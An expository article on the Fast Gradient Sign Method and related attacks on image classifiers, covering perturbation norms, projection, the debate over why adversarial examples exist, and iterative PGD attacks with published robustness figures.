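# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and perturbation sets, from images to text

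## Inputs, gradients and perturbation sets

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks with little computation. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets them wrong. The method computes one gradient of the network's loss and moves every number in the input by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Researchers first applied it to images, where such a change can be too faint to see. It later became part of stronger attacks and of training methods meant to resist them. Text consists of separate symbols and has no equally obvious small change, so the method does not carry over directly.

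### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an input x and outputs a probability for each of k classes. For an image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses. Images in MNIST, a standard small benchmark of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so each x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and k is 10. A neural network computes its probabilities in layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the weights, and θ stands for all of them.

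The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true class y. It is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives y. A probability of 0.9 makes the loss about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 makes it about 4.6. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the classifier is certainly right, because y has more than half of the probability. With k classes, the classifier is certainly wrong if the loss is above log k, which is about 2.3 for ten digits. Between these two values it may be right or wrong, so a higher loss is a good but imperfect proxy for an error.

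Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. At each step the training algorithm computes the gradient with respect to θ, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights a little way against it. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, which is how Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, introduce the subject to students. The gradient it needs, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel. If the entry for some pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. For a small change δ to the whole image, these effects add up:

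L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

The first-order approximation of the loss can be poor when the perturbation δ is large. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training by working backwards from the output layer, can also compute the input gradient ∇ₓL with little extra computation.

Backpropagation requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines as full knowledge of the model's internals and its training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels returned, sometimes for a limited number of queries. FGSM assumes white-box access but doesn't use the training data.

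### The discovery of 2013

The first adversarial examples for deep networks came from a slower procedure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f assign an image x to a wrong class l, which they picked in advance:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r and m is the number of pixels. The last condition is a box that keeps every pixel at a valid brightness. The condition f(x + r) = l is either met or not, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) inside the box, where the constant c sets the weight on the size of the change. For this they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that computes many gradients in succession and estimates the function's curvature from how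 they change. According to the restatement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they then repeated the optimisation for other values of c, looking for the one that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance.

It worked on every network and every sample they tried. They altered photographs in ways that are hard to see, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, classified every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich. The MNIST experiments show most clearly how different these changes are from ordinary noise. One network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified every training image after an average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random noise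 almost never points in a direction that causes an error.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained networks on two halves of MNIST with no image in common, then altered test images to fool a network trained on the first half. At their minimal size, the changes caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network trained on the second half. When enlarged to a size of 0.1, they caused an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A black-box attacker could therefore train a substitute network, make images that fool it, and use them on the target, although these figures come from small networks.

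The drawback was the amount of computation, since each adversarial example required its own search and each search required many gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues say this is why training on adversarial examples was not yet practical. FGSM needs only one gradient per example.

### The constrained definition

The 2013 procedure fixes the outcome and minimises the size of the change. Much of the later work does the reverse: it fixes how large the change may be and looks for the most damaging one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in the form that now serves for attack and defence alike. With x′ for the altered input, it is

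maximise L(θ, x′, y) over x′ ∈ S(x)

The perturbation set S(x) contains the altered versions of x that the rules allow. An adversarial example is a member of S(x) that the model misclassifies. This definition is untargeted because any wrong class counts, whereas Szegedy and colleagues chose the wrong class beforehand. Theoretical work still starts from the same worst case. For example, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) assumes an adversary who knows both the classifier and the true label and can move each input anywhere within a fixed distance.

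The constraint is there so that y remains the right answer for x′. Suppose that x is a picture of a 3. Without the constraint, an attacker could replace it with an ordinary picture of an 8. The classifier would correctly output 8, but the loss measured against the old label 3 would be enormous, so the attacker would have solved the maximisation without causing a mistake. A lecturer at Northeastern University notes that the unconstrained optimiser may also produce garbage that would not fool a human.

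Papers differ in how they handle the assumption that every input in S(x) has the same true class as x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three tests for a successful attack, which check whether the classifier's output on x′ differs from the true class of x′, from its output on x, or from the true class of x. The three tests give the same result if the classifier is right about x and the true class is the same throughout S(x), but otherwise their results can differ. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) builds the assumption into the definition by counting a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier (human vision, for images) puts x′ in the same class as x.

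The assumption that perturbations preserve the correct label can fail for sets that researchers use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by at most 0.4 per pixel in an attempt to change what people see. Human labellers assigned a new digit to 37% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 88% of those altered by hand. At a limit of 0.3, the shares were 21% and 26%. The researchers then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep outputting the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the altered digits, the model agreed with the human labellers in 60% of the automated cases and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but the original label was no longer correct for many of these images. Tramèr and colleagues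 also prove that a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, so any simple perturbation set is a compromise.

Gilmer and colleagues object on different grounds: attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. This weakens the claim that robustness to tiny changes makes a product secure, and it is a reason to choose S(x) to suit the application. The constrained problem is still useful for testing a model.

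### Norms and their balls

The common way to define S(x) is to limit the size of the change δ = x′ − x. A norm is a rule for measuring that size, and the inputs within distance ε of x form a ball with radius ε. Three norms recur:

- ℓ∞, the max norm, is the largest change to any single coordinate: max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length: √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs: Σ |δᵢ|.

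For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The differences between them can grow with the number of coordinates. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4, while changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the faint change to the whole image but excludes the single bright dot, and an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 does the opposite.

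*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) names ℓ∞ and ℓ2 as the usual substitutes for "imperceptible" in work on images. Goodfellow and colleagues justify ℓ∞ by the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. They argue that a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Neither norm measures what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but, for most images, is a large change in both norms.

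### Convex sets, extreme points and projection

All three balls are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in a ball lies inside it. A crescent is not convex, because the segment between its tips leaves it. A limit on the number of changed pixels also gives a set that is not convex. If only one pixel may change, the midpoint between an image with only the first pixel changed and an image with only the second changed has two changed pixels.

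An extreme point of a convex set is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. The extreme points of a square are its four corners; the middle of an edge is not one because it lies between two corners. A linear function on a closed, bounded convex set always reaches its maximum at an extreme point. The first-order approximation of the loss is linear in δ, so this applies to it, and the point where it is largest is called the linear maximiser of the set.

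Projection replaces a point outside a set with the closest point in it, usually measured by straight-line distance. For a closed, convex set, there is exactly one such point. The table shows the three balls of radius 1 around the origin and, in the last column, the projection of (1.5, 0.5) onto each ball.

| Norm | Ball in the plane | Ball in three dimensions | Extreme points in the plane | Projection of (1.5, 0.5) |
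|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | square | cube | the four corners (±1, ±1) | (1, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | disc | solid sphere | every point of the circle | (0.95, 0.32) |
| ℓ1 | diamond | octahedron | (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | (1, 0) |

Projection onto the square clips each coordinate to the permitted range, while projection onto the disc shrinks the whole vector. Projection onto the diamond subtracts the same amount, here 0.5, from the absolute value of each coordinate, which sets the smaller one to zero. With images, S(x) is usually the intersection of a ball with the box of valid brightnesses, which is convex because both sets are convex.

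Maximising the loss over S(x) can be hard even when S(x) is convex. It would be easy if the loss were also concave in the input, shaped like a single dome, because gradient ascent from any starting point would then lead to the top. But the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks. Even on an interval, the simplest convex set, gradient ascent that starts near a low peak stops there and misses a higher one. Exhaustive search is infeasible because the ℓ∞ ball for an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, and the worst input need not be at a corner. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that repeated gradient steps do well in practice, but Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

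A failed attack is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack with a named perturbation set. It is an upper bound on the share that is safe from every perturbation in that set. Gilmer and colleagues report that, by 2018, stronger evaluations had shown 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors had claimed.

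### Tokens and embeddings

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word pieces or characters from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of real numbers learned in training, and its later layers compute with these vectors. Slides for a USC course describe the input to such a network as a set of word vectors. The loss has a gradient with respect to every embedding, just as it does with respect to every pixel of an image, so an attacker can take a small step along it. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings, and a small step away from the vector for "good" will almost always end at a point that matches no token and so can't be written as text. Many perturbation sets for text therefore consist of discrete replacements, such as typing errors, characters that look alike, or synonyms.

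## One gradient-sign step: handwritten digits and a panda photograph

FGSM replaces a hard problem, maximising the loss over a perturbation set, with an easy one, maximising the first-order approximation of the loss over a cube. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL. The loss at the original image is a constant, so an attacker can influence only the term g·δ, and the problem becomes

maximise g·δ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

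The constraint limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ cannot exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. A pixel whose gradient is zero has no first-order effect, and by convention it stays where it is. Together these choices give

δ = ε sign(g), with a first-order gain of ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

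This is the FGSM step. If no entry of g is zero, x + δ is a corner of the cube and the only linear maximiser. The size of a gradient entry does not affect the step, so a pixel with gradient 0.001 moves as far as one with gradient 10. Zhang (2025) points out in *Lecture 15* that every pixel therefore reaches the edge of its permitted range and the attack uses its whole budget. If some pixels fall outside the valid brightness range, clipping them back gives the linear maximiser over the intersection of the cube and the brightness box, because this set still limits each pixel separately.

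### A worked example, and the same example in other norms

For example, a classifier with four inputs computes a score s = w·x + b and outputs class A if s is positive and class B if it is negative. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3), and an input x of class A has score 0.5. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss with respect to x has sign −sign(w). With ε = 0.1, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the input. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.65, from 0.5 to −0.15, and the output changes to class B.

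Nothing in the gradient itself calls for a sign. It comes from the shape of the cube, and a different perturbation set of the same radius gives a different step:

| Norm, radius 0.1 | Best step | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.053, 0.026, −0.013, 0.079) | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the ℓ2 ball, the best step follows the gradient and has length ε. In the ℓ1 ball, the absolute changes to all coordinates can add up to at most ε, so the best step puts the entire change on the coordinate with the largest gradient in absolute value.

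The dual norm describes all three cases at once. For a given norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of size at most 1, so the best first-order gain at radius ε is ε times the dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For the weights above, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 6.5, 3.77 and 3, which match the falls in the table. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the best step for every norm ℓp with p above 1:

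δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the normalised gradient. As p approaches infinity, the exponent goes to 0, the bracket becomes 1 and only the sign remains. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and every coordinate except the largest shrinks to 0.

At equal radius the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball, so the maximum over the ℓ∞ ball is at least as high as over the others. The table therefore does not show that max-norm attacks are inherently stronger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest comparing norms at radii that allow the same typical change per pixel, which means multiplying ε by n^(1/p) for the ℓp norm with n inputs. Here the radii become 0.2 for ℓ2 and 0.4 for ℓ1, and all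 three steps change the class.

### The error of the linear approximation

The derivation ignores the curvature of the loss. Suppose that between any two inputs the gradient changes by at most β times the straight-line distance between them. Then

|L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − g·δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖₂² ≤ (β/2) n ε²

The second inequality holds because n coordinates of size at most ε have a squared length of at most nε². Halving the radius halves the gain but quarters the error bound, so the gain exceeds the bound when the radius is small enough. The true maximum can lie above the linear estimate by at most βnε²/2, and the loss at the FGSM point can lie below that estimate by at most the same amount, so FGSM falls short of the true worst case by at most βnε². *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves the same ε² rate for the sign step in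 the max norm and for the normalised gradient in ℓ2.

We can see this rate in the four-weight classifier. With the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an input of class A, the loss starts at 0.474. For ε = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.719 after the step, but the true value is 0.771, so the error is about 0.05. For ε = 0.05, the error is 0.013, about a quarter as large.

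The bound does not apply to many real networks, because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-order terms could outweigh the linear one at a finite radius, but report that the linear term dominated in their experiments.

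### Why the number of inputs matters

Suppose a classifier has n weights that all have the same size m. FGSM pushes every term of the score in the same direction, so the score changes by εmn. Random noise that adds +ε or −ε to each pixel with equal chance pushes some terms up and others down. These effects mostly cancel, so the typical change (the standard deviation) is only εm√n. FGSM's change is therefore √n times larger, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the score by 78.4 and random noise by about 2.8, although both change every pixel by the same amount. This explains the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found between adversarial changes and much larger random ones. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so the ratio can reach 388. With unequal weights, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is smaller than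 √n. For the four weights above, it is 1.7 rather than 2.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the damage a fixed max norm allows grows with √n, not in proportion to n as Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded. This is because standard practice gives each unit smaller starting weights the more inputs it has, typically of size 1/√n, to keep its output at a stable scale. With these weights, the change from random noise does not grow with n, so the ratio between the adversarial change and the random one is still √n. They prove the √n growth for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments it persisted after training and faded as they strengthened regularisation, the penalties that discourage a model from depending too sharply on its inputs.

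### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the step on logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the four-weight example. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s and misclassified 1.6% of the images. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%. For this model, the step reaches the highest loss in the cube. The loss is nonlinear, but it depends on the input only through one weighted sum, and FGSM moves that sum as far as the cube allows.

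A radius of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. They then attacked a range of other models:

| Model | Data | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
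| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier extends logistic regression to ten classes. Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius of 0.1 applies to inputs preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a class high probability only for inputs near a stored centre.

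No theorem guaranteed these results for the deep networks, because their loss is not a function of a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted the results from how such networks are built. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units for their linear pieces, which make training easier, and they tune older sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the units respond almost linearly. The RBF network is the least linear of the four models, and its confidence fell sharply when the attack fooled it. This fits the prediction but is a weak test, because the RBF network was already a poor classifier. Deeper networks with enough quadratic units to resist the attack had high error even on their training data.

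Two simple remedies failed. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the altered images when the attack used the gradient of the whole group, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the digits as well as their labels, misclassified 97.5% of the altered images, compared with 0.88% of the originals.

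The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, recognised the animal correctly. After one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same. This value of ε corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the coloured noise usually printed between the two pictures is an amplified version of the perturbation. The example illustrates how small a successful change can be, but one image can't show how often the method succeeds against GoogLeNet.

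Goodfellow and colleagues also took one image of a 4, moved it by varying amounts in both directions along the gradient's sign, and plotted a maxout network's raw scores for the ten digits. The scores followed straight segments. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow interval around the original image, and beyond it the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, improbable pockets, scattered among ordinary inputs as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. If so, a slightly longer or shorter step should often miss them. The plot shows a broad region instead, at least for this image and network.

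### Transfer between models

Broad regions would also help explain why attacks transfer between models. A perturbation can fool a second model if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient and is large enough, even if it doesn't match the model's worst direction. An attack on one network will often meet this condition for another that has learned similar weights from similar data.

To explain why different models often agree on the same wrong class, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a stronger hypothesis, that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested the softmax classifier and the RBF network on those that fooled it. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong answer in 54.6% of cases and the RBF network in 16.0%. Part of this gap reflects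 the models' different error rates. On the examples that each model misclassified, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The linear softmax classifier agreed more often, as the hypothesis predicts, though Goodfellow and colleagues say the hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

Lyu and colleagues suggested another reason for transfer, based on a handful of pictures from one network. They computed normalised-gradient steps of radius 1 for ten MNIST digits, which barely changed the images, and then magnified the steps tenfold. With the magnified steps, a 2 lost its lower right corner and looked like a 7, a 3 grew towards an 8, and part of a 6 moved to make a 5. These changes move the digit towards another class, so a second model could plausibly react to them in the same way.

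### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from their results that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are too linear, and that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute this, beginning with the argument about dimension. As the number of dimensions n grows, the change in the score grows, but so does the score itself, provided that the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the change to the score, which determines whether the class flips, therefore stays the same.

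Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. This is compatible with the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for untrained networks. They also found that regularisation removes this growth, and Tanay and Griffin had regularised their SVMs more strongly than was best for accuracy.

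Their next objection is a counterexample. Two classes of 100 × 100 images have random noise in the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer on an image with a black right half, an attacker has to lighten that half past mid-grey, which a person would see. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. So linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, which also depend on the weights.

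Tanay and Griffin also doubt that logistic regression on MNIST is a good model for what happens to GoogLeNet. The perturbation that turns 3s into 7s is visible, and they find it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The panda's perturbation is invisible, and it looks like fine-grained noise when amplified.

Their own explanation is geometric. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and in many directions they hardly vary. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction with almost no effect on how it classifies natural images. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the flat direction changes the class of only 0.2% of the data. But a point one unit from the upright boundary is only 0.16 units from the tilted one, so a small step in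 the flat direction crosses it.

Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training set). They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven regularisation strengths and measured the angle between each weight vector and the line through the average images of the two classes. The angle was 5% of a right angle under the strongest regularisation and 92% under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. The weakly regularised SVMs had small, noise-like adversarial perturbations similar to the panda's. Tanay and Griffin proposed that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but had no experiment on deep networks to support this.

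Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reported strong experimental evidence against overfitting as the main cause. They call a numerical property of images a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and a non-robust feature if an attacker can reverse that correlation within the perturbation set. They suggested that ordinary data contain many patterns that really predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. Training a model only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these patterns.

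To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so that a standard network would assign it to a chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule that mapped each class to the next, so that a network relying on what a person sees in the picture would give the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of one network's training, a second network could not have learned from them how to classify new images.

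In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the data. Adversarial training on the original images still did much better, reaching 82.5%.

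This account also explains transfer. Different networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern matches what their account predicts.

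Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM is evidence for the linearity explanation, but they consider that explanation insufficient. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues supports a narrower version of the 2014 claim. They found that the average size of the gradient closely tracks a network's vulnerability, so an essential part of the damage is first-order. That explains why a single step can be enough, but not why the gradient is large in directions that mean nothing to people.

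Much of the tilting account also holds, but not its claim that overfitting causes the vulnerability. In a mathematical model with two bell-shaped clouds of data, Ilyas and colleagues show that vulnerability arises when the measure of distance that matters for telling the classes apart differs from the one that limits the attacker. A direction in which the data vary little can be very informative about the class, and a classifier that relies on it is then vulnerable without having overfitted. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on the same geometry and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

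Later researchers have largely adopted the feature-based view. *Ignition Phase* (2025), for example, attributes vulnerability primarily to over-reliance on non-robust features. But Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to one particular set of weights rather than to patterns in the data. An attacker who relies on such a bug needs access to the target network itself, because a substitute trained on similar data is unlikely to share it.

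## Repeating the step and projecting back: attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole distance ε. In a deep network, the gradient may change long before the step ends. For example, suppose moving a single input by δ changes the loss by δ − 5δ². The slope at the start is 1, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves to δ = 0.3, where the loss is 0.15 lower than at the start. The peak is at δ = 0.1, where the loss is 0.05 higher than at the start. An attacker who takes steps of 0.05 and recomputes the slope after each one reaches the peak in two steps and stays there.

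Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied this idea to images and called it the basic iterative method. It starts at x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Clip returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 255. They set the step size α to 1, the smallest brightness difference in an 8-bit image. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the cube.

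Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest radii, starting from 2, and larger radii up to 32 had little further effect. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where the perturbed images were unrecognisable to people. The iterative method made finer changes and caused more errors than FGSM at radii below 48, but it stopped improving beyond that. They also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class with the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images even at small radii, with errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

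### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues treated the iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a function over a constrained set. It is called descent because the attack lowers minus the loss. They also added a random start. For an image x with label y, their attack works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in S(x) by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
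2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to every pixel.
4. Project the result onto S(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

An attacker can run the whole procedure again from new random points, and needs only one of these restarts to succeed.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. With these settings, a pixel whose original brightness is 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If its random start is 105, its first three steps might look like this:

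| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | − | 106 | 106 |

The second step overshoots the limit by 1, and projection brings the pixel back to 108. In the third step, the sign of the gradient at this pixel has changed because all the other pixels have moved too. FGSM would have moved the pixel to 92 or 108 in one step and left it there.

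### Why clipping is enough

With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the lowest value allowed for pixel i is lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) and the highest is uᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε). The perturbation set contains every image whose pixels all lie between these limits. To project a point v onto it, we look for the image z in the set that minimises the squared distance

Σ (zᵢ − vᵢ)²

Each term of this sum and each limit involves only one pixel, so we can minimise the terms separately. The best zᵢ is vᵢ if vᵢ is within its limits, and otherwise the nearer limit. Projection is therefore the same as clipping each coordinate to its limits. On the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 250 with ε = 8 may lie between 242 and 255. If a step takes it to 260, clipping returns it to 255.

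For the same reason, a clipped FGSM step still maximises the linear approximation of the loss, because it moves pixel i to uᵢ if its gradient is positive and to lᵢ if it is negative. The argument fails for sets such as the ℓ1 ball, which limits the total absolute change across all pixels.

### The same models under both attacks

For each dataset, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples and measured how many test images it classified correctly under different attacks. Within each column of the table, the network and perturbation set are the same for every attack.

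| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, FGSM made the network fail on 4.4% of the images, while the strongest PGD attack made it fail on 10.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have missed more than half of the failures that PGD found. On CIFAR-10, FGSM overestimated robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

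The two attacks differ less on undefended networks, because FGSM alone removes most of the accuracy. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports 11.77% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD for another undefended MNIST network. Its PGD results for Mądry and colleagues' defended network show that a robust accuracy means little without its radius. Accuracy was 93.71% at ε = 0.3, the radius used in training, and 0.02% at ε = 0.4.

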